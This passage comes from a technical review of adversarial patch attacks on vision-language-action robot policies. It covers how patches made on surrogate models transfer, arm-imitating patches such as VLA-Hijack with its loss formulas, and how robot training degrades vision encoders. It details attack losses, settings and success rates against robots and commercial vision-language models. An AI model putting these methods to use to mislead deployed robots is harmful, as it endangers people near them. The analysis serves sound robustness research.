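The table gives average success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites, with 500 attempts per suite. Pang and colleagues made separate patches with images from LIBERO and from BridgeData V2, the collection of real robot recordings. They also adapted EDPA and UPA-RFAS to run on Prismatic, dropping the UPA-RFAS losses on attention and meaning.

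| Patch | OpenVLA, LIBERO images | OpenVLA, BridgeData images | UniVLA, LIBERO images | UniVLA, BridgeData images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75 | 68.75 | 93.08 | 93.08 |
| Random noise | 48.98 | 48.98 | 67.55 | 67.55 |
| Grey square | 48.15 | 48.15 | 74.35 | 74.35 |
| EDPA | 46.20 | 44.50 | 59.10 | 60.00 |
| UPA-RFAS | 41.50 | 43.30 | 55.85 | 56.65 |
| Vision disruption | 35.50 | 35.25 | 48.05 | 51.70 |
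| Semantic suppression | 41.40 | 36.92 | 56.50 | 51.10 |
| Joint | 33.20 | 32.90 | 45.95 | 46.85 |

The joint patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68.75% to 33.2%, a loss of 35.6 points. A random patch of the same size lowered it by 19.8 points, more than half of that loss, so the optimised pattern accounts for the other 15.8. UniVLA's success rate fell by 47.1 points, of which the random patch accounts for 25.5 and the optimised pattern for 21.6.

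The pattern's effects on the two policies are more alike than they appear from these figures. If every task that failed with a random patch also failed with the joint patch, the pattern made each policy fail about 32% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The policies produce actions differently and had different robot training, so this similarity is some evidence that the failures have a common cause in the ancestor.

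The attacker doesn't need images of the victim's surroundings. Patches made with photographs of real robots worked about as well in the simulator as patches made with simulated images. Semantic suppression even worked better with the real images, probably because they show more kinds of objects. Under this attack, OpenVLA's success rate was 41.4% with the simulated LIBERO images and 36.9% with all 6,000 real BridgeData images. When Pang and colleagues cut the BridgeData set to 500 images, the size of the LIBERO set, the success rate was 39.2%, so both the variety and the number of images seem to help the attack.

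The joint patch was only 2 to 5 points stronger on average than vision disruption alone. The difference is probably real, since the joint patch was stronger in 15 of the 16 combinations of policy, image set and suite and tied in the other. Still, most of the damage comes from disturbing the visual tokens, as it did for UPA-RFAS on OpenVLA-OFT.

An EDPA patch made with Prismatic's encoder did little more harm than a random patch. The robot still succeeded in 46.2% of attempts, less than 3 points below its rate with the random patch. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a patch made with OpenVLA's own encoder had made the robot fail every attempt. Robot training could have changed the encoder enough to spoil the patch, but the tests differ in other ways. Pang and colleagues moved the patch to a random place in each attempt, which makes any attack harder. They also describe EDPA's contrastive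 loss as acting before the projector, whereas Xu and colleagues calculate it after. They didn't test a patch made on OpenVLA itself with the same loss and random positions, so we can't tell how much weaker the attack is when the attacker has only Prismatic.

### Which tasks suffer most?

Pang and colleagues report that the attack is strongest on tasks that require locating an object precisely. They base this on results from OpenVLA, where the joint patch lowered success by 27.2 points more than a random patch on the Spatial suite but by only 8.3 points more on Long. They suggest that long tasks already fail for many reasons besides perception, so the patch causes fewer additional failures.

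The pattern looks different as a share of the tasks that the robot could complete with a random patch in view:

| Suite | OpenVLA, random patch | OpenVLA, joint patch | Share lost | UniVLA, random patch | UniVLA, joint patch | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 66.2 | 39.0 | 41% | 71.6 | 42.0 | 41% |
| Object | 48.0 | 34.2 | 29% | 64.0 | 50.2 | 22% |
| Goal | 60.2 | 46.4 | 23% | 80.4 | 68.0 | 15% |
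| Long | 21.5 | 13.2 | 39% | 54.2 | 23.6 | 56% |

The claim that long tasks are less exposed doesn't hold up, though both policies are vulnerable on the Spatial suite. OpenVLA lost nearly the same share of its successes on Long as on Spatial. Its drop in percentage points was small on Long because it rarely completed those tasks even with a random patch. UniVLA, which handles long tasks better, lost more on Long than on any other suite, both in percentage points and as a share of its successes. One might expect long tasks to be more exposed, since a misleading picture has more chances to cause a mistake.

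### Following the damage through the policy

In the experiment described earlier, Pang and colleagues compared OpenVLA's clean and patched visual tokens on frames from the Spatial suite, with a random patch as a control. The similarity was lower with the joint patch than with the random patch at every stage they measured, so the damage from a patch designed for Prismatic reaches the deeper layers of a policy that the attacker has never seen.

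The optimised joint patch changed the robot's actions only about 12% more than a random patch did. The change was measured as the distance between the actions for the clean and patched versions of each frame, averaged over all frames. This average distance, d, was then converted into a similarity, e^(−d), which is 1 if the actions are identical. The similarity was 0.48 for the joint patch and 0.52 for the random patch, which correspond to average distances of about 0.73 and 0.65. Yet on the same suite, the robot completed 39.0% of its tasks with the joint patch and 66.2% with the random one.

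Three explanations could reconcile these results. An attempt in the Spatial suite can last up to 220 steps, so a slightly larger error at each step may add up. The average may also hide a few large errors at the moment of grasping. Or a random patch might change the action in ways that do little harm, while the optimised patch pushes it consistently in a harmful direction. The measurement doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the last link, from damaged tokens to failed tasks, is the weakest part of the trace.

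### Does the attacker need the exact ancestor?

Pang and colleagues also made patches on two other public models and tested them on OpenVLA. LLaVA-1.5 has a language model from the same Llama 2 family as OpenVLA's but uses CLIP as its vision encoder. PaliGemma has a different language model, Gemma, but shares a type of vision encoder, SigLIP, with OpenVLA. The table gives OpenVLA's average success rates in percent with patches made with LIBERO images. For comparison, the rate was 49.0% with a random patch and 48.2% with a grey square.

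| Surrogate | Vision encoder | Vision disruption | Semantic suppression | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | SigLIP + DINOv2 | 35.5 | 41.4 | 33.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | CLIP | 44.6 | 44.9 | 43.8 |
| PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP | 49.0 | 49.8 | 48.7 |

The joint patch made on Prismatic did 15.8 points more harm than random noise. The LLaVA patch did 5.2 points more harm than noise, mostly on the Spatial suite, and the PaliGemma patch was no better than noise. The gap between Prismatic and LLaVA shows that a similar language model is not enough for a patch to transfer, and the PaliGemma result suggests that a similar encoder isn't either. An attacker who knows only that a robot uses a SigLIP encoder would have gained nothing from these patches.

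The patches could have failed for any of three reasons, so this comparison doesn't establish that the attack needs the exact encoder and projector. The two SigLIPs have different weights, because PaliGemma's developers continued to train theirs while the Prismatic team kept theirs frozen. PaliGemma also has no DINOv2, so its patches weren't designed to disturb that half of OpenVLA's visual tokens. Finally, the two models have different projectors.

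The LLaVA result is harder to explain by the model's similarity to OpenVLA. Pang and colleagues attribute the intermediate result to the shared language model. But vision disruption stops at the projector, so it never runs the language model, and the LLaVA patch made with that loss alone was almost as strong as the one made with the joint loss. LLaVA also takes images 336 pixels on a side, so the program enlarges each patched image before encoding it, and the patch's fine pattern falls on a different grid of squares than in OpenVLA. The shared language model may have led the two projectors to produce similar tokens, or a patch that confuses CLIP may have some effect on other image networks.

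Another explanation for the PaliGemma result is that the patches were weak. The study doesn't report how much each patch disrupts the model used to make it. A patch that barely disrupted PaliGemma would fail on OpenVLA however similar the encoders were. The same settings, including the similarity threshold of 0.45, may suit Prismatic better than PaliGemma.

Existing models allow a cleaner test. The Prismatic collection includes a model with SigLIP alone, which OpenVLA used in its experiment on frozen encoders. Because the Prismatic recipe keeps encoders frozen, this model's SigLIP should match the one in Prismatic-7B. Testing patches made on it would show how much an attacker can do with the same SigLIP but a different projector and no DINOv2.

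### Transfer between encoders in vision-language models

Transfer between encoders has been studied in a more controlled way on models that describe images. These attacks add faint noise to the whole image, recalculated for each image. When the attacker has the model's own encoder, they nearly always change the meaning of the description. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) did so in at least 93% of cases on four open models, using only their encoders and noise of up to 5% of the brightness range. Making a model describe a chosen other image was much harder, and worked in 41% of cases for one model and 2% for another. The paper left transfer between models to future work.

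*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used LLaVA, whose encoder is CLIP-L/14, as the victim throughout and changed only the surrogate encoder. An attack succeeded if a separate model judged that LLaVA's new caption no longer described the original image. The table gives success rates in percent for the paper's attack and for Attack-Bard, an older method that pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values.

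| Surrogate encoder | Grounding-Driven Attack | Attack-Bard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 (same as the victim) | 55.4 | 38.4 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| SigLIP | 34.2 | 24.6 |
| DINOv2 | 19.6 | 16.4 |

The smaller CLIP was no better a surrogate than SigLIP, even though it was trained by the same method as the victim's encoder. DINOv2, which learns without captions, was the worst. The study gives no rate for random noise in this test, so it isn't clear whether noise made on DINOv2 transferred at all. Noise made on SigLIP transferred to CLIP reasonably well, so a SigLIP-based surrogate might be expected to harm OpenVLA at least as much as a CLIP-based one. This makes it more puzzling that Pang and colleagues' PaliGemma patches did nothing. A weak patch, or the DINOv2 half of OpenVLA's tokens, is a more likely explanation than a complete lack of shared weaknesses.

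Zhang and colleagues think attacks transfer poorly because encoders rely on different parts of an image. They compared the 20% of squares that each encoder treats as most important, measuring overlap as the number of squares both chose divided by the number either chose. The overlap was 0.156 for SigLIP and CLIP-L/14, and 0.095 for SigLIP and CLIP-B/16. Two random choices of 20% would overlap by about 0.11, so the encoders agree hardly more than they would by chance. Even LLaVA and its own encoder had an overlap of 0.112. The squares that mattered for the image's description overlapped more with those LLaVA used, at 0.223, and Zhang and colleagues' attack concentrates its noise there.

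Mei and colleagues also found that noise made on one CLIP encoder can transfer poorly to a model that uses another. They made noise of up to 16 brightness levels on the ordinary CLIP-L/14 and tested it on models with other encoders. Qwen-VL, which uses a much larger CLIP, lost only 5% of its caption score, from 138.5 to 131.2. The score fell by about 6% for mPLUG-Owl2 but by 43% for MiniGPT-4. Noise made on the hardened encoder FARE did more damage, lowering Qwen-VL to 101.4 and mPLUG-Owl2 to 88.0. An attacker may therefore do better with a hardened surrogate than with one that resembles the victim's encoder.

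Using several surrogates at once helps even more. The attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded against GPT-4o in 16.6% of cases with a single CLIP encoder, and in 80.0% with three CLIP encoders and random changes to the input image. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains for attacks that make a model describe a chosen image. Against six open models, the existing PRAFAttack succeeded in 61.6% of cases on average with three surrogate encoders and 72.6% with five. With five, it also succeeded in 48.8% of cases against three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Starting from noise produced by a trained generator raised these figures by about 4 percentage points.

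These attacks are easier than a sticker attack because their noise covers the whole image and the program optimises it separately for each picture. Pang and colleagues need one small pattern that works on every scene and from every position. Weaker noise also reduced the success rate of the three-encoder attack in the study by Shahgir and colleagues, which fell to 22.5% when the limit was 8 brightness levels instead of 16. But Pang and colleagues optimised each patch on only one model. A patch optimised on Prismatic, LLaVA and PaliGemma together might transfer further, and an attacker who didn't know which pretrained model the robot was built on could then target several likely ones at once.

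### The failure on π0.5

Pang and colleagues also tested π0.5, which is built on PaliGemma. They used PaliGemma to make two patches, one for each of the robot's cameras, and placed both in random positions.

Patches made on PaliGemma, the pretrained model from which π0.5 was built, hardly worked better against π0.5 than random noise. The policy's success rate was 96.6% without a patch, 94.6% with random patches and 93.6% with the joint patches made from LIBERO images. With 2,000 attempts per figure, chance could easily account for the one-point difference between random and joint patches. Semantic suppression, the most effective of the three objectives, left a success rate of 92.2%. Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to the large changes to PaliGemma's weights during robot training and to the flow-matching action head, but they did not vary the two separately. A PaliGemma patch that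 was weak to begin with, as the surrogate comparison suggests, would have produced the same result.

The most effective patches against π0.5 were UADA patches that Pang and colleagues made on OpenVLA, a robot policy with a different ancestor, language model and action head. They lowered π0.5's success rate to 87.7% when made with LIBERO images and 82.9% when made with BridgeData images, 7 to 12 points below its success rate with random patches. If patches transferred mainly through a shared ancestor, the PaliGemma patches should have done more harm than these. The two policies were both trained on robot data, and UADA's patches can resemble a robot arm. But a matching arm can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger patches came from BridgeData, which shows a WidowX arm, while the simulator uses a Panda.

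## Is the weakness inherited from pretraining or learned from robot data?

Part of the weakness may arise during robot training, since the patches that harmed π0.5 most came from OpenVLA, another robot policy, rather than from PaliGemma, the model π0.5 was built on.

According to the inherited hypothesis, public encoders such as SigLIP and DINOv2 are already fragile, and any policy fine-tuned from them keeps the flaw. According to the learned hypothesis, robot training makes the encoder lean on a few visual cues, above all the look of the robot's own arm, and a patch works by imitating those cues or drowning them out. The two hypotheses predict different results in several tests:

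| Test | If the weakness is inherited | If robot training creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a patch on the public ancestor and use it on the policy | Nearly as harmful as a patch made on the policy itself | Much less harmful |
| Put an ordinary picture of a robot arm in view | No worse than any other picture of that size | Harmful without any optimisation |
| Use a patch on a policy with a different ancestor but similar robot data | Little harm | Considerable harm |
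| Put the public encoder's weights back into the policy | The policy stays as vulnerable as before | The policy becomes less vulnerable |

The weakness could be partly inherited and partly learned, because robot training might narrow an encoder that was already fragile. The attacks on LLaVA showed that public encoders are fragile, and the Prismatic patches partly worked, which suggests that some of that fragility survives robot training. But those patches did much less harm than patches made on OpenVLA's own encoder, and inherited fragility may not explain all of that difference.

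### Patches that look like robot arms

The hypothesis that the weakness is learned from robot data began with the appearance of finished patches. Taowen Wang and colleagues' action-output attacks produced patterns that resemble the joints of a robot arm, although their objectives include nothing about an arm. Xu and colleagues then saw the same resemblance in EDPA patches. They compute these patches using the model only up to the projector, so the arm-like pattern can't come from the language model or the action head.

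Xu and colleagues think the encoder has overfitted to the appearance of robot arms because robot datasets are tiny compared with the web images used in pretraining, and because most robot images come from a fixed camera outside the robot, so an arm takes up much of nearly every frame. OpenVLA-OFT did train on wrist-camera images, but it started from OpenVLA's encoder, which had been trained on outside views. That would explain why the adversarial patches made for OpenVLA-OFT look more like arms than those made for π0.

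However, EDPA's loss could produce arm-like patches even on an encoder that isn't especially sensitive to arms. The contrastive loss rises when a clean token resembles the patched token of a different square. The arm is the one thing present in every training image, so a universal patch can raise the loss by copying it. Suppose the arm's token is (1, 0, 0), a background token is (0, 1, 0), and the patch covers the background square. At a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.503 if the patch changes the background token to something unrelated, such as (0, 0, 1), and 0.693 if it changes it to a copy of the arm's token.

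Xu and colleagues compare only patches from robot policies. Running EDPA on the public Prismatic encoder with the same LIBERO images would test whether overfitting is what makes the patches look like robot arms. If the Prismatic patches also looked like arms, the cause would be the loss and the images instead.

This objection doesn't apply to UADA, which has no contrastive loss and optimizes its patches only to increase the error in the predicted action. Its arm-like patches are better evidence that the policy relies on the robot arm in the image, but they don't show which part of the policy is responsible, because UADA's gradients pass through all of it.

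The UPA-RFAS patches of Lu and colleagues look abstract, yet they transferred to OpenVLA-OFT better than the UADA patches did, so a patch does not need to look like an arm to transfer.

An encoder may produce arm-like tokens for a pattern that doesn't look like an arm to a person. To test this, Wang, Li and Xu used the robot's joint angles and the camera's calibration to find which image squares contained the wrist, palm and gripper, and recorded the typical range of tokens for those squares and for the background. They then scored each token by whether it fitted the arm's range better than the background's. The abstract-looking UPA-RFAS patches scored as arm-like, so judging patches by eye is unreliable evidence for or against the hypothesis that the weakness is learned from robot data.

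### An ordinary picture of a second arm

Wang, Li and Xu also ran a test without optimisation, inserting an image of an extra robot arm, which they call a phantom robot, into the camera view. The table gives average success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites, with 100 attempts per suite. They optimised the EDPA, UPA-RFAS and VLA-Hijack patches on images from the Spatial suite only.

| Attack | OpenVLA | π0 |
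|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 92.0 |
| Phantom robot | 4.0 | 45.3 |
| EDPA | 0.3 | 81.5 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0 | 76.3 |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 21.3 |

The phantom robot did more harm to π0 than the EDPA and UPA-RFAS patches. It also affected two policies with different ancestors, language models and action heads. This fits well with the hypothesis that the weakness is learned from robot data, because both policies were trained on images that show only the robot's own arm or pair of arms.

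The phantom robot result complicates the idea that these failures start with corrupted perception. The picture does contain a second arm, so an encoder that represents one is working correctly. The mistake comes when the rest of the policy has to act on a scene unlike any in its training. The image of an entire arm probably also covers more of the scene than a 5% patch, and there is no control with another object of the same size.

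π0 may have coped better because it also receives the robot's joint angles, which tell it where its arm is without the camera. OpenVLA has only one camera image and the instruction, and it outputs movements relative to the gripper's current position. It has to find the gripper in the picture.

### How VLA-Hijack targets the arm

Fu and colleagues built VLA-Hijack (May 2026) around this dependence. They argue that a policy must first locate its own arm in the image, then the target object, and only then plan a movement between them. If the policy mistakes the patch for its arm, every movement starts from the wrong place. They support the argument with attention maps in which OpenVLA attends to both the arm and the target object. The maps are consistent with the claim but don't show that the policy locates the arm first.

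According to VLA-Hijack, older patches such as UADA's add something arm-like to the picture but leave the real arm visible, which splits the policy's attention between the two. Its attack therefore tries to erase the real arm from the visual tokens and put a false one in the patch.

The suppression loss does the erasing. It takes the attention that each image square receives in the last layer of the vision encoder, S, and converts it to a weight:

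W = 1 + 2 · (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

The square with the most attention gets a weight of 3, and the square with the least gets 1. The attack then minimises the weighted average similarity between clean tokens z and patched tokens z′:

L_suppress = Σᵢ Wᵢ · cos(z′ᵢ, zᵢ) / Σᵢ Wᵢ

Suppose an image has two squares, weighted 3 and 1 by how much the encoder attends to them. If the patch makes the token of the heavily weighted square perpendicular to its clean version and leaves the other token alone, the loss falls from 1 to (3 · 0 + 1 · 1) / 4 = 0.25. Disturbing only the lightly weighted square lowers it to 0.75. Disturbing the square that the encoder attends to most therefore reduces the loss three times as much.

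Nothing in this formula refers to an arm. Fu and colleagues assume that the heavily weighted squares cover the arm, but their attention maps also highlight the target object. In practice, the suppression loss is a weighted form of the cosine loss that VEAttack and ADVLA use to disturb visual tokens in general.

The injection losses are the ones that concern arms. Both apply only to the tokens that the patch covers:

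- The semantic loss compares each of these tokens with the text vectors for words such as "robot", "arm", "hand", "claw" and "end-effector". It averages each token's highest few similarities and rewards the patch for raising them. A patch can therefore look like a claw or like an arm, and doesn't have to match every word.
- The visual loss uses a real picture of the arm. A separate program, SAM 3, outlines the arm in a clean image, and the attack averages the tokens inside the outline into one vector. The patch's tokens have to point in the same direction as this vector.

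The attack adds one of the two injection losses to the suppression loss at a weight of 0.2, switching between the two every five steps. Patches made this way caused UniVLA to fail 74% of attempts, compared with 66% when both injection losses were active throughout. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 were also less effective, with failure rates between 64% and 70%. Each failure rate comes from 400 attempts.

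The most informative experiment removed one loss at a time. Removing either injection loss made the patches noticeably weaker, but removing the suppression loss brought the failure rate down almost to its level with no attack. Fu and colleagues conclude that a false arm can't compete with the real one unless the attack hides the real one first. But the suppression loss can disturb any prominent square, so the experiment fits equally well with the possibility that most of the harm comes from general damage to the visual tokens and the arm imagery makes it worse. In support of this, Wang, Li and Xu found that VLA-Hijack greatly weakened the arm-like tokens at the real arm's location but also changed tokens all over the image, whereas UADA mostly changed those around the patch.

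### Results on twelve policies

Fu and colleagues tested patches on 12 victim models: OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA in four versions each, one per LIBERO suite. For the harder of their two main tests, they optimised the patches on the original OpenVLA-7B with real photographs from BridgeData V2, then used them in the simulator. The table gives average failure rates in percent. The figure for each model family is the mean over its four versions, with 500 attempts per version.

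| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 12.95 |
| Random noise | 31.9 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 16.08 |
| Picture of an arm | 50.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 23.45 |
| Best action-output patch (TMA on all seven numbers) | 40.5 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 21.02 |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.8 | 73.5 | 17.8 | 63.68 |

A plain picture of an arm did slightly more harm on average than the best of the eight older attacks, and Fu and colleagues take this as proof that arms are a universal focal point for these policies. But nearly all of the effect comes from OpenVLA. The picture raised UniVLA's failure rate by only 3.5 points more than noise did, and CronusVLA's by less than half a point. Even within the OpenVLA family, it raised the failure rate by 39 points more than noise on the Spatial suite but by only 4 on Goal. The test also didn't include a picture of another object, such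 as a mug, so it can't show whether the harm comes from the arm or from any realistic object in an unexpected place.

VLA-Hijack broke OpenVLA completely and UniVLA most of the time, except for UniVLA's Goal version, which failed only 17.8% of attempts. A patch optimised on UniVLA's Object version with simulated images made the Goal version fail 78% of attempts, so it is not immune.

Transfer worked in the other direction too. The patch made on UniVLA's Object version caused the four OpenVLA models to fail 96% of attempts on average.

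VLA-Hijack's patch, made on OpenVLA, caused UniVLA to fail about 72% of the tasks it could complete with a noise patch, compared with 32% for Pang and colleagues' joint patch, made on Prismatic. OpenVLA and UniVLA both come from Prismatic, so the first result is consistent with an inherited weakness. But the OpenVLA patch may have worked better because both policies learned something from robot images that Prismatic never did. The two studies used different losses and patch positions, so this comparison is only suggestive. All 12 victims also belong to the Prismatic family, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared ancestor from that of similar robot training.

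### Why does CronusVLA hold up?

CronusVLA failed only 17.8% of attempts under VLA-Hijack, compared with 9.6% under noise, even though it should have been an easy target under either hypothesis. It has the same pair of encoders as OpenVLA, and its first training stage, with single frames, used the same large collection of robot recordings. In the original LIBERO tests, it received one outside camera view and no joint angles, so it had to find its arm in the picture.

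One possible reason is its use of past frames. In tests on a real Franka arm, Li and colleagues found that the policy withstood interruptions to the camera image, while OpenVLA did badly. They credit the decoder, which weighs features from the current and earlier frames and can discount a corrupted one. That works for a brief interruption, but a patch that stays in view corrupts all the frames, so the decoder has no clean one to use.

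Other differences could matter more:

- After its single-frame stage, the policy trained for a further 50,000 steps on two real-robot datasets, and this training also updated the vision encoder. The encoder may have drifted too far from OpenVLA's for the patch to carry over.
- The LIBERO version retrieves actions from similar moments in the training demonstrations and gives them to the decoder as a starting point. This might pull a confused robot back towards ordinary movements.
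- Fu and colleagues may have tested a different release. Their CronusVLA failed 13.8% of attempts on the Long suite without a patch, while the version that Li and colleagues first described failed 31.3%. A newer release could have other inputs, such as a second camera.

The attackers optimised their patches on OpenVLA and UniVLA, never on CronusVLA, so the result shows only that patches from those two models don't transfer to CronusVLA, not that CronusVLA resists attack. It still rules out the simplest version of either hypothesis, because CronusVLA shares OpenVLA's pretrained encoders and much of its robot data but not its weakness to the same patch.

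### An attack that has to leave the arm alone

If patches work by disturbing the policy's view of its arm, an attack that isn't allowed to disturb that view should fail. Wang, Li and Xu tested this with UADA on OpenVLA, making and testing the patches on LIBERO's Spatial suite. They added a penalty for changing the tokens of the image squares that hold the robot's wrist, palm and gripper. The penalty is the squared length of each token's change divided by the squared length of the clean token, averaged over those tokens. For example, a token of length 10 that shifts by 5 contributes 25/100, or 0.25.

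A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the usual goal of causing wrong movements. When λ was small, the patch distorted the arm's tokens and often made the robot fail. As λ increased, the arm's tokens stayed closer to their clean values and the attack weakened, until it did about as much harm as a patch of random noise. Wang, Li and Xu plot these results but don't give exact figures. They conclude that disturbing the arm's features contributes a lot to the attack.

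The experiment is the most direct test so far of the hypothesis that the weakness is learned from robot data, but it has no control for the penalty itself. Self-attention spreads a patch's influence across the whole image, so any patch strong enough to mislead the policy will probably change the arm's tokens as well. A heavy penalty on changes to those tokens would then weaken the patch in general. Penalising changes to an equal number of other tokens, such as those of the bowl or bare table, would show whether the arm's tokens matter more than others.

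The result also fits poorly with how UADA patches appear to work. In measurements by Wang, Li and Xu, these patches mostly change the tokens around the patch, where they create a false arm, and leave the rest of the image largely unchanged. Such an attack should be able to keep the real arm's tokens intact and still work almost as well. It couldn't, which suggests either that small changes to the real arm's tokens matter a great deal or that the penalty was blocking something more general. The test also covers only one policy, one suite and one attack, and that attack targets the predicted movement rather than the encoder's output.

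If a policy that depends on seeing its arm fails under attack, the weakness could have come from either pretraining or robot training. Robot training may have created the dependence, or the public encoder may be easy to mislead about anything, including arms.

### What robot training does to the encoder

Comparing the encoder before and after robot training gives more direct evidence. OpenVLA did worse with a frozen encoder, so the encoder evidently has to change during robot training. *ReVLA* (Dey, Zaech et al., 2024) examined what OpenVLA's encoder lost in that training.

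Dey and colleagues trained a small network on the output of the encoder's DINOv2 half to estimate how far away each part of a picture is. The original DINOv2 gave detailed and accurate depth maps. With OpenVLA's version, a linear layer produced maps without detail, and a larger network produced the same value everywhere. DINOv2 was supposed to supply the robot's sense of space, and robot training had removed much of that ability. They attribute this to the training images, which cover a wide range of tasks and robots but come mostly from controlled laboratories with few objects and backgrounds.

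They then put the public weights back while training the rest of the policy on 73,500 recordings from a Google robot. In one version, called the flip, they restored both encoders at the start. In the gradual version, they mixed the two sets of weights:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_OpenVLA + α · θ_public

Here α rises by 0.1 every 10,000 steps, so only the public weights remain after 100,000 steps. The control is an OpenVLA model trained on the same recordings for the same number of steps, with its encoders still free to change.

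The table gives success rates in percent for picking up an object in the SIMPLER simulator. The familiar object is a Coke can, either in a setting that closely copies the training images or in scenes with varied lighting, tables and backgrounds. The unfamiliar objects are a pear, a mustard bottle and a tomato can, with and without other objects around them.

| Policy | Coke can, matching scenes | Coke can, varied scenes | Unfamiliar objects |
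|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.7 | 53.0 | 16.2 |
| OpenVLA, trained further on the same recordings | 36.1 | 36.1 | 13.5 |
| ReVLA, flip | 54.4 | 41.7 | 28.7 |
| ReVLA, gradual | 60.0 | 52.1 | 27.8 |

The fairest comparison is with the control, because it had the same extra training. Restoring the public encoders roughly doubled success on unfamiliar objects. The gains were larger when other objects surrounded the target. In one such scene, OpenVLA reached for the Fanta can nearest the arm, while the gradual version hesitated and then took the tomato can it was told to pick up. Restoring DINOv2 alone helped less, with success rates of 21.3% for the flip version and 25.9% for the gradual version.

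These results support one part of the learned hypothesis, that robot training narrows what the encoder can do. They also qualify OpenVLA's finding about frozen encoders. The encoder may need to change while the language model learns to control a robot, but the flip version shows that the policy can later work adequately with the public weights.

Similar losses appear in whole models. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic on tasks that need general visual knowledge. OpenVLA did much worse in nearly every category, and worst on traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather symbols, which are all rare in robot recordings. It kept its ability only for colour, which robots need to tell objects apart. The paper's ICML 2026 version reports that ordinary fine-tuning on actions degrades the model's visual representations.

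In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot data. Mixing in ordinary picture questions at a ratio of one to one did not prevent the loss. But guessing should score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and its encoder might still detect the objects well.

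*MAPS* (2025) cites further studies which found that fine-tuned policies attend to irrelevant parts of unfamiliar scenes and react too strongly to background changes. Developers have responded by freezing the encoder and training a separate copy alongside it, by penalising departures from a frozen "teacher" model, or by blending old and new weights, as in ReVLA.

Some evidence suggests that the loss is shallow. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces failures under new camera angles, lighting and visual noise mainly to a shift in the policy's visual representations. A very small update to those representations, learned from a single demonstration, restored much of the performance. If a small correction is enough, the encoder probably still captures most of the information but passes it to the later layers in an unfamiliar form.

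None of these studies tested adversarial patches, and an encoder that copes better with new objects isn't necessarily harder to attack. Still, losing much of the encoder's detail about objects and depth could plausibly make a policy more vulnerable to patches. The policy would depend more on whatever the encoder still represents well, and the arm is in nearly every training image. This loss of detail would also help explain why patches made on Prismatic work less well on OpenVLA.

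ReVLA would allow a direct test, because it differs from the control mainly in its encoders. Attackers could optimise an EDPA patch on each policy's own encoder and place both patches in the same positions. If the weakness is learned, ReVLA should fail less often than the control, and its patches should look less like arms. If it is inherited, the two should fail about equally. None of the patch studies described above attacked ReVLA. Restoring the public weights would also have a drawback, because anyone could then download the robot's exact vision encoder, as with the world action models.

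## Does the action head shield the robot, or is it a weak point of its own?

Attacks on visual tokens that stop OpenVLA completely do much less to π0 and π0.5. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, EDPA raised π0's failure rate by only 31 points. UPA-RFAS patches made on OpenVLA barely affected π0, and patches made on PaliGemma did hardly more harm to π0.5 than random noise. Both policies produce their actions by flow matching, which OpenVLA does not use. Researchers have offered four explanations:

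- The action head corrects its output over several steps, and Pang and colleagues think this smooths out the disturbance before it reaches the robot.
- Robot training moved π0.5's encoder so far from the public one that patches made on PaliGemma no longer fit it. Pang and colleagues propose this as well.
- π0 trained on wrist-camera pictures from the start, which Xu and colleagues think kept its encoder from relying too heavily on one view of the arm.
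- The attacks changed the wrong quantity. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that π0 and π0.5 break easily when the patch targets the steps by which they build an action.

The action head protects the robot if the smoothing explanation is right, but it gives an attacker another way to compromise the robot if Tae and Lee are right.

### How flow matching produces an action

A flow-matching head starts with random numbers, one for each number in the action, and turns them into an action in small steps. At each step, a network receives the current numbers along with the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. It outputs a velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction each number should change. The update is

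A(τ + Δτ) = A(τ) + Δτ · v(A(τ), o)

Here o is everything the robot observes, v is the velocity, and τ runs from 0, where A is pure noise, to 1, where A is the finished action. π0 takes ten steps, so Δτ is 0.1.

To train the network, developers mix a recorded action A with random noise ε to get A(τ) = τ · A + (1 − τ) · ε. The network learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the action.

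Suppose a patch changes one velocity by 1 at the first step and has no direct effect on later steps. The first update moves the corresponding action value by an extra 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If all the later velocities stayed the same, the finished action would be off by 0.1, a tenth of the original error. But the later velocities will change, because the network receives the shifted value as input. Whether the shift shrinks or grows depends on what the network has learned.

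In the simplest case, only one action is correct, so a perfectly trained network always moves the action toward it. This correction shrinks the shift and removes it entirely at the tenth step. In a harder case, −1 and +1 are equally good, as when an arm can pass an obstacle on either side. The network first moves the action toward the average of the two, then toward one of them as the noise fades. If the starting number is −0.05, the action ends at −1 without a patch. A shift of 0.1 at the first step puts the number just above zero, and the action ends at +1. The table shows the gap between the patched and unpatched numbers.

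| Correct actions | After step 1 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Two, equally good | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 2.00 |

With two good actions, the shift shrinks a little and then grows to 20 times its original size. If the number had started at −0.5, both runs would have ended at −1 and the patch would have had no effect on the action. So the same ten steps can erase an early error or turn it into a different movement.

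### Does denoising smooth out a bad picture?

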